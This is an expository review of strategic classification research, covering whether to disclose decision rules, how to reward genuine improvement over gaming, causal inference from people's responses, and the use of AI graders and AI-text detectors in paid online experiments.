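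In one of their examples, scores are spread evenly from 0 to 2, and people with 1.9 or more are qualified. Passing is worth 1, and raising a score by 1 costs 1. If the designer has to publish the cutoff, the best choice is 2, the highest possible score. Everyone who starts at 1 or above can reach it at a cost of no more than 1, so the 45% of people between 1 and 1.9 pass without being qualified.

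Now suppose people think there is a 90% chance that the cutoff is 1.8 and a 10% chance that it is 2. At a score of 1.8, they expect to pass with 90% probability. Going on to 2 would cost another 0.2 and add only 0.1 to their chance of passing, so they stop. Only people who start at 1.9 or above find it worth going to 2, since it costs them at most 0.1. The real cutoff is 2, so all the qualified people pass and nobody else does.

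The designer in this example reveals nothing that people didn't already believe, so the example supports silence. With a small change, it supports partial disclosure. Suppose people initially give a 90% chance to a cutoff of 1, 9% to 1.8 and 1% to 2. If the designer stays silent, only people who start at 1.99 or above bother to reach 2, and nine-tenths of the qualified people fail. If the designer truthfully announces that the cutoff isn't 1, the chances of 1.8 and 2 rise to 90% and 10%. Every qualified person then passes, while the others are still too unsure of the cutoff to take the last step.

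This only works while people hold a false belief about the cutoff. An unqualified person who starts at 1 spends 0.8 to reach 1.8 and is still rejected, and after a year or two of such rejections applicants would stop believing that the cutoff is 1.8. The designer may also find it hard to defend relying on this confusion once people learn what the rule was. It seems safer to use partial disclosure to correct beliefs that help nobody, such as the belief that an AI assessor gives no weight to intuition when it does.

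The model also assumes that people can find their best response. Cohen and colleagues prove that this can take an exponential number of steps when many rules are possible, although it is manageable for linear rules with few features. Choosing what to reveal is NP-hard for the designer if people's beliefs can take any form. Most of Ebrahimi and colleagues' participants couldn't find the best response to a single rule with two unequal weights, so a designer should test any partial disclosure on people before relying on it.

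### When the designer keeps changing the rule

Applicants often know last year's rule but not this year's, as when universities publish past admission cutoffs. Shao, Xie and Yang (2025), in *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, study a designer who learns which rule to use while deciding on applicants one at a time. In their model, people who can't see the current rule respond to a weighted average of the earlier ones, in which each rule counts γ times as much as the one after it. If γ is close to 0, people respond mostly to the latest rule they know of, while if it is close to 1, they also give weight to much older rules.

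Shao and colleagues prove that hiding the current rule can multiply the designer's worst-case number of mistakes by 1/(1 − γ) in some situations, which is a factor of 2 when γ is 0.5 and 10 when γ is 0.9. In other situations the factor is k, the largest number of starting points from which people can reach the same final features.

The number k matters because secrecy also hides information from the designer. When people know the rule, those who can't pass have no reason to change anything, so the designer sees their natural features. When they don't know it, a rejected applicant may have changed some features in vain. The designer then sees only the final features and can't tell which of the k possible sets of original features the person had, which makes it harder to learn from the mistake. Publishing the current rule avoids this problem, much as revealing the outcome of a random draw does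 in the setting Hutton and colleagues study.

These results assume that one of the available rules would make no mistakes if people responded to it. A designer who already knew that rule could keep using it until the public's average caught up, and publishing it would then make no difference. The disadvantage of secrecy comes from experimenting with rules that people can't see. Shao and colleagues' figures are also for the worst possible sequence of applicants, so an ordinary lender should expect a smaller penalty.

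*Collective dynamics of strategic classification* (Couto, Barsotti and Santos, 2025) models lenders and borrowers who keep adapting to each other by moving towards whatever has been working. Lenders can set a low, medium or high bar. Unqualified borrowers can fake their details with little effort or put more effort into improving their finances. Without any help for borrowers, lenders tend to become strict, and qualified people need a lot of effort to prove they qualify. If lenders tell rejected applicants how to qualify, which researchers call algorithmic recourse, many more borrowers may choose to improve their finances.

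The improvement isn't always permanent. When strict lenders give this advice, the model can cycle. As more borrowers improve, lenders relax, which makes faking worthwhile again, so lenders become stricter and borrowers go back to improving. Retraining faster doesn't necessarily help, and in some cases it leads to unqualified borrowers mostly faking.

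## Rewarding improvement rather than gaming

Telling rejected applicants how to qualify for a loan helps the lender only if those who follow the advice become more likely to repay. The classifier's designer therefore has to choose features and weights so that the easiest way for applicants to get a better prediction is to become more likely to repay. Using only features that applicants cannot change would prevent gaming, but it would also give them no reason to improve.

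### Studying, cheating and copying

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, model a person who divides a fixed amount of effort among several activities. Each activity raises one or more features, and the designer can see only the features. If the person spends x₁ hours on the first activity, x₂ on the second and so on, feature i becomes

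Fᵢ = fᵢ(α₁ᵢx₁ + α₂ᵢx₂ + …),

where α₁ᵢ is what an hour of the first activity contributes to feature i, and the function fᵢ allows for diminishing returns.

In their main example, a teacher grades students on a test and on homework. Students can study, cheat on the test, or look up the homework answers online. Suppose that an hour of each activity adds these points:

| Activity | Test score | Homework score |
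|---|---|---|
| Studying | 2 | 2 |
| Cheating on the test | 3 | 0 |
| Copying homework | 0 | 3 |

Cheating is the fastest way to raise the test score and copying is the fastest way to raise the homework score, but only studying raises both. If the test has weight w in the final grade and homework has weight 1 − w, an hour of studying adds 2 points to the grade, cheating adds 3w, and copying adds 3(1 − w). Studying is the best response for any w between 1/3 and 2/3. If the test counts for 80%, cheating adds 2.4 points an hour, so students will cheat.

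Suppose the material is harder, and an hour of studying adds only 1 point to each score. Studying then adds 1 point to the grade whatever the weights are, while the better of cheating and copying always adds at least 1.5, so no weights will make students study. A more complicated formula wouldn't help either, because a student can replace an hour of studying with 20 minutes of cheating and 20 minutes of copying, get the same two scores, and use the remaining 20 minutes to raise them further. In the original example, the same swap would take 80 minutes, so it isn't worth making.

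Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that swaps of this kind are the only obstacle. If no combination of other activities takes less effort and produces features that are at least as good, some set of weights makes the desired activity a best response. So if any reasonable rule works, a linear one does too. They call a rule reasonable if better features never lower the reward and a person can always gain by raising at least one feature. They also give a fast algorithm that either finds suitable weights or shows that there are none.

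A pass mark doesn't meet their definition, because students who have already passed gain nothing by raising their scores. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) extends the approach to pass-or-fail rules and to people who are unsure how the classifier works or which features affect which others.

Diminishing returns change which weights are suitable, but not whether suitable weights exist. If most students are already close to full marks on homework, extra work of any kind might raise the homework score by only a quarter of the amount in the table. The teacher then has to give homework more weight, and the test should count for between 1/9 and 1/3 of the grade.

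Differences between students are a bigger problem. Suppose one student can gain 4 points an hour by cheating on the test, and another can gain 5 points an hour by copying homework. The first will study only if the test counts for between 33% and 50% of the grade, and the second only if it counts for between 60% and 67%. The teacher could get either of them to study, but not both with the same weights.

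If students start using a chatbot that adds 10 points an hour to their homework scores, no weighting of the test and homework will make them study. But the teacher can also change how much each activity raises scores. If the teacher supervises the test so closely that cheating adds only 1 point an hour, grading on the test alone will make students study.

When gaming is hard to prevent, it helps to combine features that the same honest effort raises but that people have to game separately. Kleinberg and Raghavan suggest this for a restaurant review site, which could rank restaurants on both their ratings and number of visitors. A restaurant can pay for good reviews or pay people to check in, but better food improves both measures.

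The theorem is about incentives, not accuracy. The weights that make students study may not be the ones that best predict what they know.

### Knowing which features cause the outcome

The teacher in this example knows that studying leads to learning, but employers and lenders are often less sure what causes the outcome they care about. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, describe a software company that finds that good engineers contribute more to open-source projects. If contributing makes people better engineers, rewarding contributions will help applicants improve. If good engineers simply like to contribute, the reward will lead applicants to do unpaid work that teaches them nothing. The company's data on past applicants can look the same in both cases.

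Miller and colleagues measure the improvement caused by a rule f as

I(f) = average outcome after people respond to f − average outcome before.

Miller and colleagues say that a rule encourages improvement if I(f) is positive, and gaming otherwise. They then prove that anyone who can reliably design rules with a positive I(f) can also work out the direction of causation. For example, if applicants can change only their contributions and the designer finds a rule that improves their skill, then contributions cause skill. If the designer correctly reports that no such rule exists, they don't. Records of natural behaviour usually can't settle such questions, so the designer needs either outside knowledge or an experiment. Miller and colleagues stress that it is still possible to design good incentives, since researchers have established many causal relationships.

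A designer doesn't always have to reward causal features, the ones that change the outcome when people change them. Rewarding a test score can make students study, even though the score doesn't cause knowledge. Miller and colleagues give a similar example with a causal feature X and a proxy Z, where the rule rewards only Z. If changing both together takes less effort than changing them separately, people will raise X as well and the outcome will improve. If the effort needed to change one doesn't depend on the other, people will change only Z. If work on Z makes X harder to maintain, X will fall and the outcome will get worse.

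Some responses to a classifier do harm that its designer may never measure. Kleinberg and Raghavan cite Virginia Eubanks's concern about a tool that predicts which children are at risk, partly from their families' use of public services such as food stamps. Parents who know this may avoid asking for help they need.

### Learning causes from people's responses

A designer who doesn't know the causes may be able to learn them by watching what happens when people respond. Bechavod, Ligett and colleagues (2020), in *Gaming Helps! Learning from Strategic Interactions in Natural Dynamics*, imagine a university whose past data show that two things predict success: an applicant's school grades and the make of car the parents drive to the open day. Suppose the university scores both on the same scale and the two scores have always been identical. Rules based on grades, on cars or on any mixture of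 the two then fit the past data equally well.

If the university gives grades and cars a weight of one half each, some families will rent better cars. A car that scores 2 points higher raises an applicant's predicted success by 1 point but does not change their actual success. When the university refits its rule on all the data, the weight moves from cars to grades. Bechavod and colleagues prove that repeated refitting can recover the true effect of every feature.

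This learning has several drawbacks. The designer learns only about features that people change, and ordinary refitting may never lead people to change some features. In one of the paper's examples, the second of two features matters twice as much as the first, but the initial rule favours the first. Everyone therefore changes the first feature. The designer learns its effect exactly and gives the untested second feature a weight of zero, so nobody ever changes the second.

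Bechavod and colleagues solve this by putting a large weight on features that nobody has changed yet. A lender using this method would sometimes reward features that may turn out to be worthless. It would also need many borrowers. According to the paper's guarantee, doubling the number of features takes more than eight times as many people to reach the same accuracy, although a real lender may need fewer.

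The method also requires people to actually change their features. If applicants forge their grades, the university will see higher grades without better results and may conclude that grades don't matter.

Hidden causes can also mislead a decision-maker who refits the rule. For example, students from richer families may have both higher scores on the SAT, an American admissions test, and better grades at university, so the decision-maker can mistake the effect of family background for an effect of the SAT. Harris, Ngo and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Instrumental Variable Regression*, address this by treating changes in the rule as an experiment.

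Suppose a university gives the SAT more weight in some randomly chosen admission rounds, and the average score in those rounds rises by 40 points. If these applicants do no better at university, raising an SAT score doesn't improve performance. Suppose that in other rounds the university gives more weight to school maths grades, which raises those grades by 0.2 points and later university grades by 0.1. Each extra point in maths then seems to raise university grades by half a point. Family background can't explain these differences, because it is the same on average whichever rule the university uses. Economists call the rule an instrumental variable, and a standard method called two-stage least squares can estimate the effects of many features at once.

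Harris and colleagues tested the method on partly simulated admissions data in which the SAT had no effect on university grades. Ordinary regression wrongly found an effect, but their method didn't. The method's error shrinks with the square root of the number of applicants, so an estimate ten times as precise takes 100 times as many people. A university that makes only small changes to its weights will see only small responses, so it will need even more applicants.

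The rule must also affect the outcome only through the features the designer measures. Harris and colleagues accept that this may fail in car insurance, where drivers can respond to a pricing rule by driving more carefully in ways the insurer doesn't record. The rule must be unrelated to people's backgrounds too, so applicants must not be able to wait for a round whose rule suits them. Both papers assume that the designer sees everyone's outcome, but a university can't learn how the applicants it would normally reject would do without admitting some of them.

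### Causal features and predictive ones

Even when a feature is causal, the designer has to decide how strict to make the rule. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* assumes that people's outcomes change along with their features, so someone who raises a score from 60 to 70 becomes as likely to repay a loan as someone who was at 70 all along. In the paper's single-score case, the most accurate cutoff is lowest if nobody responds to the rule, highest if every response is gaming, and in between if people improve.

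As an illustration, suppose there is one applicant at each score up to 100, and each is willing to raise their score by up to 20 points. The chance of repayment follows an S-shaped curve, from 12% at a score of 50 to 50% at 60, 88% at 70 and 98% at 80. If the improvement is real, these are the approximate results:

| Cutoff | Most accurate if | Mistakes per 100 people | Extra people able to repay |
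|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | Nobody responds | 13.6 | 6.6 |
| 74.5 | Responses are improvement | 2.7 | 5.6 |
| 80 | Responses are gaming | 3.9 | 3.0 |

The lowest cutoff produces the most improvement, but about 20 people stop at a score of exactly 60, where half of them will default. The highest cutoff is nearly as accurate as the middle one but gives up almost half of the improvement, because most of the people who respond to it would have repaid anyway. The paper also finds that when the designer can't estimate how much people will improve, a rule designed for gaming is usually a better substitute than a naive rule.

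None of the three cutoffs helps people who are too far below it to try to reach it. *Shaping Human-AI Interactions to Provide Improvement Pathways and Balance Competing Objectives* (Naggita, 2026) studies how to set several targets instead, so that more people have one within reach.

The assumption that better features bring better outcomes is reasonable for skills and savings, but not for proxies such as phone calls. The paper's best-response formula suggests reducing the weight on proxies rather than dropping them or weighting them fully. In the earlier example with constant costs per unit, applicants made calls instead of deposits because a call added 3 points for a cost of 1, while a deposit added 5 points for a cost of 5. If the lender cuts the reward for a call to 0.9 points, deposits add more points per unit of cost, and applicants have no reason to make extra calls.

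The lender loses some accuracy by giving calls so little weight, but if deposits really do make people more likely to repay, it gets improvement in return. With quadratic costs, people would make some extra calls at any positive weight, so this compromise would not eliminate gaming entirely.

Harris and colleagues also argue that using proxies can be unfair. Two applicants may be equal in everything that affects the outcome, and equally able to improve it, but one may find the proxy easier to change. A rule that departs from the causal weights can then give them very different scores.

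### The cost to the people judged

Making a rule more accurate can place a greater burden on the people it is supposed to accept. In *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018) measure social burden, the average cost to qualified people of being accepted, including those who would find the cost too high and give up. In the earlier cutoff example with equal costs for everyone, raising the cutoff from 60 to 70 cuts the mistakes from 20 to 10 but increases the average burden from 0 to about 7. Raising it to 80 removes the last 10 mistakes but increases the burden to about 26.

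Milli and colleagues prove that this trade-off is unavoidable when features that indicate a better outcome are always harder to reach. Any rule that is more accurate than the naive one once people respond to it also imposes a higher social burden. They argue that designers should often choose a rule between the naive one and the most accurate one. After a natural disaster, for example, the people who most need aid may be the least able to produce extra evidence of their need, but an aid organisation that accepts every claim will run out of supplies.

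The burden often differs between groups. If every change takes one group twice as much effort or money as another, and their qualified members are otherwise alike, its burden is twice as high. The gap then widens whenever the designer raises the cutoff. The effort or money required can differ even when a policy looks neutral. Milli and colleagues cite research on universities that gave new parents of either sex an extra year before their tenure decision. The gap between men's and women's tenure rates grew, possibly because the men had more time for research during that year.

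A gap can also arise between groups with equal costs but different scores. Using 301,536 American credit scores, Milli and colleagues found that among borrowers who repaid their loans, black borrowers tended to have lower scores than white borrowers. Raising the cutoff therefore increases the burden on creditworthy black borrowers more than on creditworthy white borrowers. The researchers assumed a constant cost per point instead of measuring it, so the data support the direction of the effect but not its size.

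### When subsidies backfire

In *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation*, Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan (2018) study a designer who must use the same rule for two groups with different manipulation costs. They prove that any unqualified people who pass belong to the group with lower costs, and any qualified people who fail belong to the group with higher costs.

An obvious remedy is to pay part of the disadvantaged group's costs. Hu and colleagues show that this can leave both groups worse off. In their example, natural scores in each group are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and being accepted is worth 1. The designer pays 44% of the disadvantaged group's costs and is free to choose a new cutoff:

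| | Without the subsidy | With the subsidy |
|---|---|---|
| Cutoff | 0.398 | 0.546 |
| Unqualified people accepted, advantaged group | Scores from 0.272 to 0.4 | None |
| Qualified people rejected, disadvantaged group | None | Scores from 0.3 to 0.348 |
| Cost to a disadvantaged person with a score of 0.4 | 0 | 0.71 |

The subsidy makes the two groups' costs more alike, so the designer can raise the cutoff to stop gaming by the advantaged group without rejecting as many qualified people from the other. The designer's error rate falls from 6.4% to 2.4%. But the higher cutoff harms the disadvantaged group more than the subsidy helps them, and nobody in either group gains.

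Hu and colleagues found other examples with simpler costs, so the effect is more than a mathematical curiosity, but not every subsidy causes it. A designer can prevent it by keeping the old cutoff when the subsidy starts. In practice, that may take an outside commitment, because the designer would gain by raising the cutoff.

The result also depends on what the subsidy pays for. Hu and colleagues assume that changing a feature never makes anyone more qualified, as when a test-preparation course teaches only exam tricks. *To Give or Not to Give?* (2025) considers a subsidy that makes genuine improvement cheaper and leaves the cost of manipulation unchanged. This subsidy leads more people to improve and, under some assumptions about costs, benefits the designer too. Once the subsidy is large enough, increasing it further also narrows the gap between groups in how many people improve.

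These subsidies can also create good incentives when no choice of weights could. When an hour of studying added only 1 point to each score, no grading formula let the teacher get students to study. Free tutoring that doubled the gain from each hour would be enough, as long as the test then counted for between a third and two-thirds of the grade.

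## Paying participants in experiments by an AI's score

A researcher running a one-hour online experiment can change little except the bonus, whereas a school can also offer tutoring to make studying more worthwhile. Setting a bonus is easy when answers are either right or wrong. Essays, captions and conversations have to be judged, and some researchers now use language models such as ChatGPT to do this.

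### Why researchers use AI graders

The main attraction of an AI grader is its low cost. In *When an AI Judges Your Work*, Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026) had ChatGPT and three graduate students grade the same 4,160 image captions. ChatGPT's grades cost $11.67, and one author spent a day writing and running the script. The students took an average of 54 hours each and cost $6,480 in total, more than twice the participants' total earnings. An AI grader can also work fast enough for researchers to pay people immediately, and researchers can use the same model and instructions for every participant.

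In 1976, the economist Vernon Smith set out three conditions for an incentive in an experiment. Participants must want more of the reward (monotonicity), the reward must depend on their actions in a way they understand (salience), and it must outweigh their other motives, such as wanting to finish quickly (dominance). An AI grader mainly puts salience at risk. Participants who earn a dollar for a caption that ChatGPT rates as interesting have to guess what will get that rating, whereas those who earn 50 cents for each correct sum know what to do.

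Money doesn't always outweigh other motives. Gneezy (2026), in *Experimental methods*, describes a study from 2000 in which people who received a small payment for answering IQ questions did worse than people who received nothing. He also cites a review in which incentives improved performance in only about half of the studies. Researchers often have little guidance on how much to pay. *Incentive-Tuning* (2026) reviews 88 papers on how people make decisions with AI help, 47 of which mention both base pay and a bonus. It finds that researchers set the maximum bonus by rule of thumb.

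An incentive also fails if a participant hands the whole task to a language model. In *Artificial Effort* (2026), promising models $0.50 for each correct answer did not affect their accuracy. The paper suggests that researchers could use this to tell people from machines, for instance by checking whether a larger bonus improves answers. But people often don't respond to bonuses either, so a lack of response is weak evidence of automation.

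### Grading conversations for thoughtfulness

Conlon (2024), in *Memory Rehearsal and Belief Biases*, used an AI grader to keep people engaged. Participants named nine classes they had taken at school or college, some of which had gone well and some badly. They then discussed three of these classes with a chatbot, writing about 200 words in each conversation. A week later, Conlon tested how many of the nine they remembered.

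GPT-4 graded each conversation from 0 to 100 for thoughtfulness. Conlon drew one response from the whole study to decide each person's bonus. If that response was a conversation, its grade set the chance of winning, so a grade of 70 gave a 70% chance. Each extra point raised that chance by one percentage point, and there was no cutoff at which people could stop trying. Conlon told participants about the grading but not that GPT-4 would do it.

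The grading influenced what people wanted to talk about. When Conlon asked participants to explain their preferences, 37% mentioned that some classes would be easier to discuss thoughtfully. Letting participants choose their topics could therefore have biased the results, because those who talked about their successes would have differed from those who talked about their failures. Conlon avoided the problem by assigning topics at random to 95% of participants and dropping the rest from the analysis.

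He also didn't use the grades as an outcome measure. The main outcome was memory, and participants recalled 72% of the classes they had discussed, compared with 46% of the others. Anyone who got a good grade without really thinking about the classes would have made this difference smaller. An AI grader is fairly safe when it only has to keep people working and the researcher measures the outcome another way.

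### Captions written for ChatGPT or for a person

Almog and colleagues tested whether the grader's identity matters. In November 2024, they recruited 208 people in the United States through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and asked each to write captions of 150 to 400 characters for 20 photographs. They told 105 participants that ChatGPT would grade the captions and 103 that a graduate student would, and neither group knew about the other.

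The graders scored each caption from 0 to 3 on how interesting, effortful and accurate it was, for a total of up to 9. A caption earned $1 if it ranked in the top 30% for its photograph. Participants also received $8 for taking part, and they earned $14 on average for about 75 minutes. Only the assigned grader's scores affected pay, but ChatGPT and three graduate students graded every caption. The averages were:

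| | Written for a person | Written for ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Length in characters | 229 | 251 |
| Seconds per caption | 94 | 85 |
| Captions with pasted text | 10.4% | 20.1% |
| Grade from ChatGPT | 6.32 | 6.05 |
| Grade from the graduate students | 4.97 | 5.07 |

ChatGPT gave lower grades to the captions written for ChatGPT, while the graduate students gave them slightly higher grades. A researcher who used only ChatGPT as a grader would therefore have reached the opposite conclusion from one who used only the students.

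Much of the disagreement comes from length. An extra 100 characters raised the graduate students' grades by about 1 point and ChatGPT's by about 0.5. The captions written for ChatGPT were 22 characters longer, which alone should have raised the students' grades by about 0.22 points. The students graded them only 0.10 points higher, so at equal length they were about 0.12 points worse. ChatGPT graded them 0.27 points lower, a gap that grows to about 0.38 at equal length. Across several ways of grading, Almog and colleagues estimate that quality at a given length fell by 12% to 21% of a standard deviation.

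Pasting also helps to explain the students' grades. The students preferred captions with pasted text, which were twice as common in the ChatGPT group. Their grades did not differ significantly between the groups among captions with pasted text or among those without. ChatGPT's grades were lower for the ChatGPT group for both kinds of caption, so outside help can't explain the whole effect.

The evidence on pasting is weaker than the reported p-value (below 0.0001) suggests, because Almog and colleagues' test treats each caption as a separate observation, and people who pasted once tended to keep doing it. 26 participants pasted in at least 18 of the 20 rounds and produced about three-quarters of all the pasted captions. The difference between the groups is about 200 captions, which ten people who pasted in all 20 rounds could produce.

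### Gaming or weaker motivation

Participants may have tried to game ChatGPT, but if so, they did it poorly, since ChatGPT gave their captions lower grades than the ones written for a person. Neither group knew how its grader treated length. Almog and colleagues suggest that people expected a human to prefer something short and polished, but the human graders rewarded length about twice as much as ChatGPT did. Participants in the Kenyan trial also often changed their behaviour in the wrong direction when they couldn't see the rule.

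Almog and colleagues lean towards weaker motivation as the explanation. They asked participants how happy a high score from their grader made them, apart from the money. On a five-point scale, the average was 4.41 for people with a human grader and 4.09 for people with ChatGPT. This fits the idea that pleasing a person is more rewarding, but it doesn't show that this difference led to worse captions. The time people spent on the task gives little support for weaker motivation. The ChatGPT group was faster overall, but it also pasted more, and the difference in time disappears once pasting is taken into account.

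Another possible explanation for the extra pasting is that participants expect a human grader, but not a chatbot, to penalise AI-written text. Almog and colleagues cite a study in which people who assessed applications to a non-profit organisation marked down cover letters that seemed to come from ChatGPT, although nobody had told them to.

The comparison at equal length also has a weakness. The grader's identity changed how much people wrote, so captions of the same length may come from different kinds of people. A 240-character caption is longer than average for the human-graded group and shorter than average for the ChatGPT-graded group. If keener people write more, the person who wrote it in the human-graded group is probably keener than the one in the ChatGPT-graded group, and that difference explains part of the gap in quality. ChatGPT's raw grades, which don't have this problem, are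 also higher for the human-graded group.

Two more groups would help to separate the explanations. A group paid a flat fee would show what captions people write when no bonus depends on them, which neither existing group can. Another group could learn beforehand how much ChatGPT rewards length. If they still wrote worse captions for ChatGPT than for a person, wrong guesses about how much it rewards length could not be the reason.

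How much this matters in practice depends on what the captions are for. A company that just wants good captions might be satisfied with ChatGPT as the grader, since human readers liked the results slightly better. A researcher studying how people write would be less satisfied, because one caption in five contained text that the participant may not have written.

### Paying people to predict a detector

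Pasting is an imperfect sign of AI use. People can paste from their own notes, or read an AI's answer on a phone and type it in. So Almog and colleagues also asked participants whether they had used a tool like ChatGPT to help write any of their descriptions, and assured them their answer wouldn't affect their pay. Only 13 of the 208 said yes.

They then offered each participant $1 for correctly guessing whether Originality.ai, a program that tries to detect AI-written text, would classify any of their descriptions as written by ChatGPT. This time 29 said yes, including 13 of the 26 heaviest pasters and 13 people who had never pasted anything. Almog and colleagues conclude that the paid question reveals AI use better and can identify users whom a record of pasting would miss.

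But the dollar rewards a correct forecast of the detector's output. Let p be the participant's estimate of the probability that the detector will flag at least one caption. Answering yes earns $1 with probability p, and answering no earns $1 with probability 1 − p. The best answer is therefore yes if p is above one half and no if it is below, and whether the person used AI matters only through its effect on p.

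Consider someone who wrote all 20 captions without help. If the detector wrongly flags each human-written caption with probability a, and these errors are independent, then

p = 1 − (1 − a)²⁰.

| False-alarm rate per caption | Chance of at least one false alarm in 20 | Best answer for an honest non-user |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18% | No |
| 2% | 33% | No |
| 3.4% | 50% | Either |
| 5% | 64% | Yes |
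| 10% | 88% | Yes |

With a 5% false-alarm rate, an honest participant who didn't use AI and understands the odds should answer yes. This wouldn't be a lie, because the question is about what the detector will do. Some of the 13 people who said yes without ever pasting may have reasoned this way, while others may have retyped an AI's text, and we can't tell which from their answers.

For someone who used AI in k of the 20 captions, the chance of being flagged is

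p = 1 − (1 − d)ᵏ(1 − a)²⁰⁻ᵏ,

where d is the chance that the detector catches an AI-written caption. Suppose a participant used ChatGPT for one caption and believes that d is 30% and a is 1%. Then p is 42%, and the best answer is no. Someone who used ChatGPT for all 20 should answer yes unless they think the detector catches fewer than 3.4% of AI-written captions. The bonus therefore gives heavy users a good reason to say yes, yet half of the heaviest pasters said no. Some may have pasted their own text, and others may have thought a dollar too little for an admission.

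Tests of Originality.ai have found false-alarm rates both below and above 3.4%. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) reports that it wrongly flagged about 2% of short human-written reviews. Epoch AI, a research group, tested a version available in June 2026 on human-written passages of about 500 words. It flagged 4% of the passages overall and 10% of the fiction, while two rival detectors, Pangram and GPTZero, flagged none of the passages.

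The captions are much shorter than those passages. A 240-character caption has about 40 words, and even the 400-character maximum allows only about 65. *Minimum Word Counts For Scans* (2026), a help page from Originality.ai, warns that accuracy falls for texts under 100 words. The company's website won't scan anything shorter, although its API will. Jabarian and Imas left Originality.ai out of their test on texts under 50 words because it did not score some of them.

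False alarms may also cluster on people with a particular style. In the extreme case, a detector with a 5% false-alarm rate would flag every caption by 5% of honest writers and none by the rest, instead of flagging at least one caption by 64% of them. Most participants won't know these figures, and many probably gave the answer that seemed most natural. The paid question may then have worked partly because it let people admit to AI use indirectly. If so, the money wasn't what made their answers truthful.

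For the bonus itself to encourage truthful answers, non-users must think that the detector will probably clear them, and users must think that it will probably catch them. More generally, if a correct yes pays Y and a correct no pays N, people should say yes when

p > N/(Y + N).

The researcher has to choose the two prizes so that this cutoff falls between the beliefs of non-users and users. For example, paying $4 for a correct no and $1 for a correct yes moves the cutoff to 80%. A non-user who expects a 64% chance of a false alarm should then say no, and a heavy user who feels sure of being caught should still say yes. Choosing the prizes this way requires knowing roughly what both groups believe.

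A simpler improvement is for the software to choose one caption at random, show it to the participant and ask whether the detector will flag it. The risk of false alarms would then no longer build up over 20 captions, so a participant who didn't use AI should say no as long as the false-alarm rate for that caption is below 50%. However, someone who used AI for that caption but expects to escape detection will still say no.

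Researchers who want to measure AI use rather than people's opinions of detectors should probably ask directly and pay the same for any answer. They could ask, "Did an AI tool write any of the words you submitted? You will receive $1 whatever you answer." The flat payment rewards neither honesty nor a wrong answer. A separate question could cover other kinds of help. One of Almog and colleagues' participants had only asked ChatGPT what a white umbrella was doing in a photograph of a cupcake, and no detector could find that kind of help in the caption.

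### Choosing the bonus and the criteria

Almog and colleagues paid by rank so that participants' beliefs about the grader's leniency couldn't affect the results. If they had paid for every caption above a fixed grade, people who thought ChatGPT was generous might have tried less hard than people who expected a strict human. With a rank bonus, the top 30% of captions earn a dollar however generous the grader is, so the researcher knows the total cost in advance.

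The disadvantage is that participants who game the grader take bonuses from those who don't. Suppose 20 out of 100 captions are AI-written and all 20 reach the top 30. The writers of the other 80 compete for the remaining ten bonuses, so their chance of earning one falls from 30% to 12.5%. They would lose nothing under a fixed threshold. Almog and colleagues used a threshold in their pilot study and got similar results, so the choice may not have mattered much for their question.

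Rank bonuses also require a way to break ties when grades are whole numbers. Almog and colleagues drew lots among captions tied at the cutoff. *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (2026) describes an experiment that paid $150 to the top 10% on an exam and broke ties with three numerical questions that nobody could answer exactly. Paying only the top 10% gives little incentive to anyone who expects to finish in the middle. Conlon's method of turning the grade into a chance of winning needs no tie-breaks or cutoffs.

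Almog and colleagues chose three criteria partly because they thought a mixture would be harder to game. A mixture is most likely to work if each criterion requires a different trick, as in Kleinberg and Raghavan's example of ranking restaurants on both ratings and visits. The criteria of being interesting and being effortful seem open to the same trick, since a few vivid adjectives could raise both grades. Accuracy is more useful because invented details lower the accuracy grade.

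Each grading criterion also needs its own prompt. When Almog and colleagues asked ChatGPT for all three grades at once, it sometimes gave the same grade and justification for more than one criterion. They solved this by asking about each criterion separately. This took 12,480 requests instead of 4,160, but the total cost was still under $12.

A single criterion is easier for participants to understand and suits a study of how people respond to it. *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026) told some writers that they would be graded on originality and others that they would be graded on technical quality. The second group saw a rubric covering organisation, grammar, spelling and punctuation, and was told that creativity would not count. Telling people what the grader ignores removes some of the guesswork that may have misled the caption writers.

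### Naming the grader and discouraging outside help

Researchers who tell participants that an AI will grade them should expect people to adapt to it, by pasting more or by presenting themselves as more analytical, as Goergen and colleagues found. Not mentioning the AI, as Conlon did, doesn't remove the effect, because some participants will assume that a machine is grading them and others won't. Their responses will then differ in ways that add noise the researcher can't trace.

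Experimental economists have a strong rule against lying to participants, which limits the alternatives. According to Gneezy, most accept withholding some information but not making false statements. By that standard, researchers may leave GPT-4 unmentioned but may not promise a human grader and then use GPT-4. The rule also protects later studies, since people who learn that researchers lie about payment may ignore the incentives in them.

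Researchers can block pasting to reduce outside help. Almog and colleagues cite work by Veselovsky and colleagues, who estimated that about 30% of Prolific participants used a language model in a summarising task, and that restricting copying and pasting halved this share. Almog and colleagues chose not to block pasting because they worried it would give people the idea of gaming the task. Blocking would also have removed their best measure of outside help, and people could still have retyped the text. Many studies could sensibly compromise by allowing pasting but recording it, then checking whether the results hold without the participants who pasted heavily.

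Even tiny bonuses may tempt people to look for outside help. *ChatBench* (2025), a study of how people answer test questions with a chatbot, tried paying 10 cents per correct answer. The researchers worried that participants would turn to Google or ChatGPT, but found little sign of it. In 63 of the 66 cases where someone changed a wrong answer to a right one, the new answer matched what the study's own chatbot had told them.

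A warning about a detector may do little on its own. Tabach (2026), in *Can Humans Detect AI?*, gave 21 people a chatbot to help them write opinion pieces and warned 12 of them that an AI detector would scan the result. Both groups copied almost everything from the chatbot. Their overlap scores, where 1 means an exact copy, were 0.95 for those warned and 0.98 for the rest. The sample was very small, and the warning mentioned no penalty or lost bonus, so a warning that put money at stake might work better.

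### Checking the grader against people

Before paying anyone, researchers can have people grade a sample of the texts and compare their grades with the model's. Çelebi and Penczynski (2026), in *Much Ado about Prompting*, gave language models the written instructions that human annotators had used to classify messages from economic experiments. The models agreed with the annotators in 82–88% of cases. This is encouraging for sorting messages into categories, such as whether someone made a promise, but grading how interesting a caption is depends more on taste.

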